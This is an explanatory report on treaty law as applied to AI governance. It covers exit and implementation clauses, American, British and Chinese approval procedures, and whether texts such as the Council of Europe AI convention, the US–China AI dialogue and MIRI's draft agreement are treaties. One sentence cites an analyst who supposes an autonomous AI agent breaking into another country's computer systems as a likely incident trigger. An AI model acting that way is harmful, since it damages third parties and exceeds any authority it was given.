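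An agreement may lack an exit clause because it has an end date. In the random sample that Koremenos (2016) describes in *The Continent of International Law*, over 80 per cent of economic agreements had a fixed duration, compared with just over half of environmental ones. She argues that governments choose these terms to suit the problem, rather than simply copying standard clauses from other treaties.

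States leave treaties more often than lawyers used to assume, though still rarely. Helfer's 2005 study found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a party through withdrawal. Many withdrawals were routine, as when a state leaves an old labour convention because it has ratified the revised version. Helfer counted only treaties with an exit clause, so his data cannot show whether having one makes states more likely to leave.

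Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts only 572 unilateral exits between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications. It leaves out withdrawals that states coordinated with one another, which explains some of the gap between the two datasets, but they also count ratifications very differently. The safest conclusion is that withdrawals are a small fraction of ratifications in both.

Withdrawal is often a bargaining tactic. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, in Good Authority's *Good to Know: Exiting an International Organization*, report 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022. About two-thirds were attempts to negotiate change, and half of the departing countries later returned. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas know of no organisation that has refused to let a member leave, even where its founding treaty had no exit clause. That seems right as a description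 of practice, although some organisations maintained that the absent states were still members.

Helfer argues that easy exit encourages more states to ratify and may let them accept deeper commitments, since they can leave if the treaty turns out badly. But easy exit also makes each state less willing to rely on the others. A government might hesitate to dismantle its largest AI data centres if a rival could withdraw three months later and keep its own. A longer notice period would reduce that worry but might deter the governments whose participation mattered most.

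Even a lawful withdrawal can damage a state's relations with the treaty's other members. Schmidt estimates that they ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state over the following seven years, and the effect is stronger when the withdrawal attracts more attention. After withdrawals from security and economic treaties, they also ratify fewer agreements with that state on other subjects. Schmidt found no similar decline among states outside the treaty, which suggests that a withdrawing government mainly loses the trust of the partners it left.

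## What do domestic implementation clauses do, and what happens without them?

The negotiating states write a treaty's implementation clause together, and it binds every party. Each state's own constitution and statutes determine who must approve a treaty and whether that state's courts can apply it, and other governments have no say in those rules. People often confuse these domestic rules with the implementation clause because both involve parliaments.

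### Treaties with no implementation clause

A party must carry out a treaty whether or not the treaty has an implementation clause. If carrying it out requires a new law, the party has no excuse under Articles 26 and 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for failing to pass one, even if its parliament refused. The party can usually choose its own method, but it must achieve the result the treaty requires.

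A missing clause matters more when private people or companies do what the treaty is meant to stop. A state is generally responsible for what its officials and agencies do, not for everything its residents do. Suppose a treaty provides only that no party shall train an AI system above a certain size. A government that trains one breaks the treaty, but if a private company in its territory does so without official help, the government can argue that it has complied. An implementation clause removes that argument by requiring each party to prohibit the same conduct by everyone under its jurisdiction. Omitting the clause would leave a large gap in a treaty on frontier AI, because private companies train most of the leading systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, accordingly included domestic duties in the model treaty it published in November 2025.

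### When a breach of domestic procedure voids consent

Article 27 allows one exception, set out in Article 46, which Somalia tried to use without success in its dispute with Kenya. Article 46 covers only domestic rules on who has the power to conclude treaties, so a state that consented properly but then failed to pass the necessary laws can't use it.

The breach of those rules must also be "manifest", which Article 46 defines as objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice. Under Article 45, a state can no longer make this argument if it learns of the defect and then behaves as though the treaty were valid.

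The clearest case for invoking Article 46 would be a US president who deposited the ratification of a treaty a week after the Senate had publicly voted it down, since the other parties could hardly claim not to know about the vote. Article 46 would be much harder to invoke if a president signed an agreement that took effect on signature and senators later objected that it should have come to them. The United States makes most of its binding agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a foreign government would not see the lack of one as a sign that anything was wrong.

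### Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has one of the fullest implementation clauses in any arms control treaty. Article VII begins with a general duty: each party has to take the "necessary measures" to carry out the convention, following its own constitutional procedures. The article then becomes more specific. A party must:

- prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids to states, and pass criminal laws to that effect
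- apply those criminal laws to its own nationals abroad
- set up or designate a National Authority as the contact point for other parties and for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the convention
- tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

*Information About the Convention*, on the website of India's national authority, for example, explains the duty to criminalise. The OPCW stresses that the threat of terrorism has made national laws more important. Its guide for governments, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), sets out best practices by theme.

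Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not prescribe the text of any law or specify whether a national or regional legislature should act. This flexibility was probably unavoidable in a treaty that now has 193 parties with very different constitutions, but it also makes weak implementation harder to challenge. Twenty-five years after the convention entered into force, dozens of parties had still not passed laws covering everything the OPCW asks for. A party with no implementing law breaches Article VII, but the ban on chemical weapons still fully binds it.

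### The 1998 act and a burnt thumb

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, after the Senate approved it by 74 to 26. Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998. For about eighteen months, therefore, the United States was a party without the criminal law that Article VII of the Convention required, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it could not have used Congress's delay as a justification.

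The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act makes it a federal crime to use or possess a chemical weapon, with a possible death sentence if someone dies. It also lets the president refuse an international inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception. A refusal would therefore be lawful in the United States, but the United States could not use its own statute to justify it to the convention's other parties.

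The best-known prosecution under the act arose from a personal dispute, not war or terrorism. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes. Bond stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical on Amazon. She went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob. Haynes nearly always saw the chemicals, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

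Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that her chemical-weapons conviction could not stand. Six of them based this on their interpretation of the act. In the United States, the states handle most local crime, and these justices would not read a federal statute as taking over that role unless Congress had clearly indicated it. They found no clear indication in the act's very broad definition of a chemical weapon.

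The majority doubted that a treaty about chemical warfare covered Bond's conduct, but did not decide the question. If the convention did require parties to punish such assaults, state law could meet that obligation, as ASIL's *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority* points out. Pennsylvania already had laws against assault. A court can therefore read an implementing statute more narrowly than its wording suggests without putting the country in breach.

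Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito wanted to decide *Bond* on constitutional grounds, according to Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014). The question was whether a treaty can give Congress power to pass a law it could not otherwise pass. The Supreme Court had held that it can in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which concerned a migratory bird treaty, and the majority in *Bond* did not revisit that precedent. The issue arose only because the government had given up the argument that Congress could pass the law under its power to regulate interstate commerce. A statute limiting large AI data centres would be much easier to defend under the commerce power, so it would probably not need *Missouri v. Holland*.

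### *Medellín*, or an obligation that did not bind the courts

Some treaties, which American lawyers call "self-executing", operate as domestic law without an implementing statute. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) defines a self-executing treaty as one that "has automatic domestic effect as federal law upon ratification". A non-self-executing treaty binds the United States internationally, but American judges can't enforce it until Congress passes an implementing statute.

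José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, was on death row in Texas for the rape and murder of two teenage girls. The police had not told him that he could ask them to notify the Mexican consulate, as required by the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a 1963 treaty separate from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Mexico took the United States to the ICJ, which ruled in 2004 that 51 Mexicans were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reconsidered, by whatever means the United States chose. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the ruling, but the Texas courts refused to do so.

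The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Nobody disputed that the ICJ's ruling bound the United States under international law, but the Court had to decide whether it was also law inside the country. The duty to obey the ICJ comes from Article 94 of the UN Charter, in which every UN country "undertakes to comply" with rulings in its own cases. The majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act later. It noted that Article 94 does not use "shall" or "must", and that the only remedy the article provides is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

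Anthony Aust lists "undertake" as a treaty word, and the Supreme Court's reading does not contradict him, because a country can use the word to bind itself without instructing its judges. Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Souter and Ginsburg, dissented because he thought the Constitution's clause making treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" required the Texas courts to apply the ruling without further legislation.

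The president's memorandum did not help Medellín either, because the Supreme Court held that turning a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law is Congress's responsibility, and Congress had not done it. The Death Penalty Information Center's *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case* records that Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The ICJ had ordered the United States to prevent the execution while the court considered a further request from Mexico. Although the execution was lawful under American law, the ICJ found in January 2009 that the United States had broken international law by violating that order.

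If Congress passes a statute that is inconsistent with an earlier treaty, American courts apply the statute, even if the treaty is self-executing. The other parties can still hold the United States to what it promised in the treaty.

### Four American approval routes

American presidents can make a deal with another government in four main ways:

| Route | Who approves it | Binding under international law? | Example |
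| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate treaty | two-thirds of the senators present | yes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Congressional-executive agreement | majorities in both houses, before or after the deal | yes | 1972 interim agreement on Soviet and American strategic missiles |
| Sole executive agreement | the president alone | yes | recent security agreement with Ukraine |
| Political commitment | the president or an agency | no | 2026 Islamabad memorandum with Iran |

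Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement in advance, through a statute that authorizes the executive branch to make it (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Congress can also vote on a finished text, as it usually does for large trade agreements. Some executive agreements instead get their authority from a treaty that the Senate has already approved. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, updated in September 2026, finds that the State Department's recent reports on executive agreements cite statutes most often and earlier treaties least.

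The exact limits of a president's power to make international agreements alone are unclear. The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements that settle financial claims between countries, but it has said little about the wider power to "conduct foreign relations", a phrase the State Department often cites but the Constitution does not contain. Presidents have used sole executive agreements for some major matters, including the 1940 exchange of destroyers for bases.

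All three binding routes bind the United States equally under international law, though some are harder to complete than others. But if a sole executive agreement requires money or new criminal laws, the president still needs Congress to act. A president who avoids the Senate may therefore end up with an agreement that binds the United States but that the government lacks the legal power to carry out.

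Congress has limited how the government can make arms control agreements. Under a provision first enacted in 1961 and now in the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* (2021), the government may not rely on existing statutes to take action that would "obligate" the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". It needs either a Senate treaty or further legislation. Congress added the words about military significance in 1994, which left more room for minor agreements. The Nixon administration chose legislation for the 1972 interim agreement in the table, and Congress approved the agreement by joint resolution.

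The provision has two weak points. A political commitment does not legally bind the United States, so presidents can argue that it falls outside the restriction. In 1991, for example, President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of thousands of tactical nuclear weapons and invited the Soviet Union to do the same, without submitting a treaty. It is also unclear whether "armaments" would cover frontier AI. The term would probably cover a significant enough cap on the systems that the armed forces use in combat, but it might not cover a cap on commercial training runs, even if generals considered that cap far more important than a cut in the number of tanks.

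### Reporting non-binding deals to Congress

For a long time, American officials could make political commitments with hardly any disclosure. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of executive agreements, but the executive branch did not apply it to non-binding ones.

In 2023, the American law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway published the first empirical study of non-binding agreements. They built two databases, one of joint statements and communiqués and the other of more formal non-binding agreements, with more than 3,000 texts in total. That total is a minimum, because they could count only the texts they could obtain. It still shows that the United States routinely uses political commitments in its diplomacy, and that the few famous ones, such as the Iran nuclear deal, are not typical. The study also found that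 nobody in the executive branch had been collecting or monitoring the agreements centrally, and that no one systematically reported them to Congress or the public.

Congress had amended the act by then, in December 2022, effective September 2023. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* explains that the amended act covers, for the first time, "qualifying non-binding instruments". These are texts that could reasonably have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or that the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. The State Department must now send the leaders of Congress a monthly list of these instruments, with the text and legal authority for each. It must also publish most of them within about four months.

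In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used the minority's right to ask for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The diplomatic notes then appeared in the State Department's report for May.

The reform exempts many non-binding texts from reporting to Congress, namely those made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway think the reform leaves substantial gaps. Even so, the State Department has reported a non-binding understanding on military uses of AI. But if the Pentagon made a similar deal on its own authority, Congress might never see it.

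The reporting law, U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, also requires the State Department to describe any new statutory or regulatory authority that the government expects to need to implement a binding or non-binding text. It records Congress's view that the executive branch should not commit to specific legislative wording in any such text without authorisation. Although unenforceable, this view gives American negotiators a reason to prefer a clause like Article VII, which requires a result, over one that dictates a statute.

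In its rules for applying the law, the State Department (2023) defines a "significant impact" partly by whether a text requires changes to US law to satisfy its commitments. The department therefore assumes that a political commitment, like a treaty, may need implementing legislation.

### The United Kingdom's 21 days

The British government negotiates and ratifies treaties, but under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 it must lay most of them before Parliament for 21 sitting days. It can ratify a treaty after that time if neither house has voted against it. Parliament does not have to debate the treaty or vote on it.

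If the House of Commons objects, the government can explain why it wants to ratify anyway, which starts another 21-day period. The Commons can object each time, so in theory it could block a treaty indefinitely. The House of Lords can only require the government to explain why it wants to ratify. In January 2024 the Lords voted by 214 to 171 that the government should not ratify its new asylum treaty with Rwanda until further safeguards were in place. The government ratified it in April. In exceptional cases, a minister can skip the whole procedure.

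The act defines a treaty as a written agreement that is binding under international law, so a political commitment doesn't go through this procedure. A Lords committee complained in 2022 that the government had avoided scrutiny by using a non-binding memorandum for its first asylum deal with Rwanda.

Parliament has much more power over implementation. British courts do not treat a ratified treaty as domestic law until a statute gives it effect, so the United Kingdom has no real equivalent of a self-executing treaty. Governments normally get the legislation through before they ratify. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, for instance, and the United Kingdom ratified the convention the following month. This order avoids the eighteen-month gap that the United States had. It also means that if Parliament refuses to legislate, the treaty usually does not bind the country at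 all.

### China's treaty procedure law

China has regulated the same steps since 1990 with its Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties. Under this law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises most of the legislature's powers between its annual sessions, decides on the ratification of "treaties and important agreements". The State Council, China's cabinet, approves others that need approval, and the rest only have to be filed.

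The first group includes political and boundary treaties, extradition treaties and any agreement that provides for ratification. It also includes agreements that conflict with Chinese laws. A treaty that required China to change its statutes on AI would therefore probably go to the Standing Committee, which can change most of those statutes itself. The committee decided to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996.

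The law applies to treaties, agreements and other documents "of the nature of" a treaty or agreement. As in Britain, it does not cover purely political commitments. Because the Communist Party's leadership controls both bodies, a foreign government has less reason than it would in Washington to fear that the legislature will reject a signed treaty. It can be less sure of what happens afterwards, because the Chinese constitution does not settle the rank of treaties in domestic law. Under the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, treaties may not contravene the constitution, but China could not rely on that rule to excuse a breach, just as the United States could not rely on *Medellín*.

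### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause obliging its parties to pass criminal laws. Its negotiators were worried mainly about governments. In October 2003, however, officials seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. A private Malaysian company had made them for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. The company denied knowing what the parts were for, and the Malaysian police cleared it. Malaysia had been a party since 1970 but did not pass a comprehensive law on the export of such goods until 2010.

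The UN Security Council addressed the gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private groups that try to make, acquire or transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This is one of the most demanding implementation provisions in international law. Although the resolution is not a treaty, it binds states because they promised in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

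Using an implementation clause as the test of a treaty would thus misclassify both texts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bound Malaysia all along, and a clause like Article VII would not have changed the treaty's legal status. It might, however, have led Malaysia to pass an export law before the centrifuge parts left the factory.

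## Which government agreements on AI are treaties?

Of the main texts on AI that governments have adopted, only the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty, and it is not yet in force. The closing statements of the four AI summits are political commitments. The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is probably also a political commitment, although they never published a joint text. The accord that President Trump signed with six technology companies a few days later is not an international agreement.

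| Text | Final clauses | Status in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | ratification, entry into force, accession by invitation, withdrawal | treaty, not in force |
| Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summit texts (2023–2026) | none on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal | political commitments |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | none | probably a political commitment |
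| US–China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | no published text | political commitment at most |
| White House accord (September 2026) | irrelevant, because the other signatories are companies | not an international agreement |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is meant to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

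The text of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) leaves little doubt that it is a treaty. Most of its provisions begin "Each Party shall". States have to deposit an instrument of ratification, acceptance or approval, the English and French versions are "equally authentic", and the last chapter is headed "Final clauses". The only strong indicator it lacks is a court to settle disputes. Under Article 29, parties settle them by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, as they do under many treaties.

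Article 30 requires five ratifications for entry into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Once three months have passed since the fifth ratification, the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. A fifth ratification on 10 January 2027, for example, would bring the convention into force on 1 May.

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026: twenty states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and the European Union. Only the EU had ratified. It did so on 15 May 2026, during a meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies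 Council of Europe AI convention*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU member state has signed separately.

The Council of Europe lists the EU under "Parties" on its website. That is premature, because the convention is not yet in force.

The preamble of the Council of Europe's AI convention calls for a "globally applicable legal framework", but the convention limits who can join. Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that helped negotiate the convention can sign it. Some of those outside states, including Australia, Mexico and Argentina, have not signed. China and India took no part in the negotiations, so they cannot join at present. Under Article 31, the Committee of Ministers can invite such states only after the convention enters into force and only with the unanimous consent of the parties,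 so any party could block an invitation to China.

Leaving the convention is much easier. Under Article 35, a party can denounce it at any time without giving reasons, and the denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since notice was given. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes effect a year after notice.

The convention also has a general implementation clause, Article 1(2), which requires each party to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to it. Parties must also set up independent oversight bodies and report on their progress within two years of joining. These duties are less specific than the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement to pass criminal laws.

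Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, Norway has also promised to apply them, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Many provisions leave parties similar discretion. For example, each party must assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but decides for itself whether they do.

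The exemptions matter more for frontier AI than any of the final clauses. The convention does not cover national defence. A party also does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is excluded too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore mostly not apply to the world's most capable model until the company training it released it, and would not apply to a model an army trained for its own use, even after deployment.

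*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, suggests two reasons why so few signatories have ratified the convention. Ratification often requires parliamentary approval and legal checks that signature does not. Entry into force would also start the work of the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives that would monitor the convention and might gradually develop shared expectations about what it requires.

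The article also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal of support. That is a fair description of its present effect. Portfolio points out that signatories still have an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. But the convention's obligations are so flexible that it is hard to think of an ordinary AI policy that would breach this duty.

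### The summit texts

Governments have held four large summits on AI, and each ended with a text that has no provision on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal.

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but its operative language is mild. The governments "resolve to work together" and "encourage" developers to be transparent about how they plan to handle dangerous capabilities. The British government published the text with a list of the countries represented.

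At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration in which they "affirm" their dedication to international cooperation on AI. They attached a "Statement of Intent" on safety research. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement the next day. China attended but did not endorse that statement.

About sixty countries, including China, India and France, supported the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. The governments "affirmed" a list of priorities, such as making AI accessible and sustainable. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to join. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

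The United Kingdom refused to join the political commitment on AI only five months after signing a treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention. Governments evidently care about what they endorse even when it creates no legal obligation, so a refusal to join is not evidence that a text is binding.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced the widest agreement. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration when India published it, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. In the declaration, the participants "take note of" several initiatives, including a charter on access to AI that is described as voluntary and non-binding. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He endorsed the declaration a day later, so he is unlikely to have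 thought it created international legal obligations.

The Maroua Declaration was a treaty, but it marked a specific boundary on a chart. The AI summit texts contain hardly anything precise enough for a state to breach. Their verbs, their lack of a ratification procedure and the conduct of the governments that adopted them all suggest that those governments did not intend to be legally bound.

### Two announcements from Washington and Beijing

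After Xi Jinping and Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on it (South China Morning Post, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to set up the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Each government announced this in its own text. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet that appeared late on 25 September. China's is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which the state news agency published the next day. The provisions on AI are almost the same:

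| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Creation | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | the same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | agreed to establish one | agree to establish one |

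*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American wording from the fact sheet. The two versions are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated them together.

The United States and China could not agree on what to call AI, but this does not affect whether they made a treaty. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term. China kept "AI" in its own text, though its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

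A treaty does not require a joint document either. Britain and the United States formed one in 1940 by exchanging notes on naval bases. But they addressed those notes to each other, while the September texts are announcements to the public.

There is also little evidence that the two governments intended to create legal obligations. China described the results as "deliverables and understandings". Its list also mentions the two countries' alliance in the Second World War and says that the United States welcomes two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. After the eight points, Xinhua adds that the two militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government announced a similar plan to put the AI dialogue into a separate document.

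On Klabbers's view, the case that the two governments made a treaty would be stronger, because both committed to establishing an incident channel. Even then, it would be hard to say what they owed each other, because neither text specifies what counts as an incident, how soon a government must report one or who receives the report.

Governments can make a communication channel the subject of a treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. They set it up through a memorandum of understanding that their representatives signed in Geneva and that took effect the same day. The memorandum was a binding agreement, and the United States published it in its official treaty series. Each government "shall be responsible" for the link on its own territory and must ensure that messages reach its leader promptly. An annex specifies the cable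 route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment.

An AI incident channel would also need more domestic preparation than a telegraph line. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US broadcaster Voice of America, cites Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, who says both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for alerting each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country. The article also cites Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, who thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship can support.

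### The November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that nine days before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Two days before the meeting, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

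The September texts are too vague to show whether the governments held the exchange they promised. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and The Korea Times had suggested in September that the November date referred to that meeting. If the governments meant a separate session between officials, there was no public record of one by 28 November. They had also not published a signed agreement on the dialogue or the channel by then. The vagueness of the texts is one more reason to doubt that the governments meant their promise to be legally binding.

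Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports both versions. A system that picks individual targets during a battle might break the first rule but not the second.

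China's account was more general. Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That quotation does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

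The claim that Trump and Xi reached an agreement on military AI rests mainly on one minister's television interview, and courts give little weight to what one side says afterwards about its intentions. This is weaker evidence of a treaty than the September announcements, which matched each other. If the leaders did make a binding oral agreement, neither government could easily prove its terms.

A written text may still emerge. If American and Chinese officials signed or exchanged a document on the dialogue in September, the document could count as a "qualifying non-binding instrument" under the American reporting law. The State Department would then have to send it to Congress and normally publish it by about the end of January 2027.

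### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

Even an enforceable version would not be a treaty, because the companies are neither states nor international organisations. In 1952 the ICJ dealt with a harder case, about a concession that Iran's government had granted the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1933. The League of Nations had first helped settle a dispute about the company between Britain and Iran. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain sued, arguing that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments. The Court found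 that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. Britain had not signed it, and it did not regulate relations between the two states. The Court held, by nine votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction.

The White House accord is a much easier case because only one government took part and all six companies are American. The United States could make the accord binding by writing its terms into a contract, a licence condition or an act of Congress. American courts could then enforce those terms, but a breach would give China no claim under the accord.

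The same applies to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Britain and South Korea announced them, but it was sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, that promised at the Seoul summit to publish plans for managing severe risks.

Governments could still use these promises as the basis for a treaty. If the United States and China each agreed to make its own developers hire outside auditors, the agreement would be between states and could bind them under international law. The companies would still not be parties, so if one refused an audit, the other government's complaint would be against the state that had failed to enforce the requirement.

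## Would the draft agreements on frontier AI be treaties if states signed them?

No government has accepted limits on frontier AI as strict as some researchers want, so the researchers have drafted their own agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed one (the MIRI draft) on 18 November 2025. If the United States and China signed it as it stands, it would very probably be a treaty, even though the word "treaty" is no longer in its title. It is much less clear when it would begin to bind them and how other states could join.

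### From "treaty" to "agreement"

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft's fifteen articles would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of calculations used in training. Between 50 and 100 existing models were already over that limit in mid-2025. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each party would also have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s in a declared, monitored facility.

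An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

The September draft appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters warned that they were "not well-versed in international law". Most of the limits were the same, but a new International Superintelligence Agency would carry out the inspections. Each party would have one vote in the agency's annual conference, and the agency would also have a fifteen-seat council that included all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

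The later version replaced "Treaty" with "Agreement" throughout and, in Article I, changed "shall not develop" superintelligence to "does not develop". Barnett, Scher and colleagues (2025) announced the November report in a forum post. A commenter there, presumably a co-author since they called the report "our paper", described the change of name as "mostly rhetorical".

The change of name makes no legal difference, because the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty covers agreements with any title. The change of verb matters slightly more, because a government that wanted to deny it was bound could argue that "does not develop" only describes its policy. That argument would be even weaker if the agreement had a French text, because French legal drafting routinely uses the present tense for obligations.

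"Shall" also remains in several important places. Each party "shall report" its larger training runs in advance, and a withdrawing state "shall give notice" and "shall cooperate" with inspectors.

### Would the signatories intend to be bound?

The rest of the wording points strongly towards a treaty. The states are "Parties", they "have agreed as follows", and in Article I they promise to carry out "all other obligations" in the agreement. Each "agrees to ban and prohibit" the largest training runs and "undertakes" not to interfere with the others' satellites and other means of surveillance. Nearly all of these terms are on the treaty side of Anthony Aust's word list.

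Under Article X, parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI work in countries outside the agreement. That exception would be unnecessary if the agreement imposed no obligations.

The withdrawal clause is also good evidence, because a party may leave only if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and must give twelve months' notice.

The dispute clause is weaker evidence, because it does not provide for a court. Under Article XI, a party that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to provide clarification. If this does not resolve the complaint, it can go to the Executive Council. Since the council acts by consensus, it could not find the United States or China in breach without that country's agreement.

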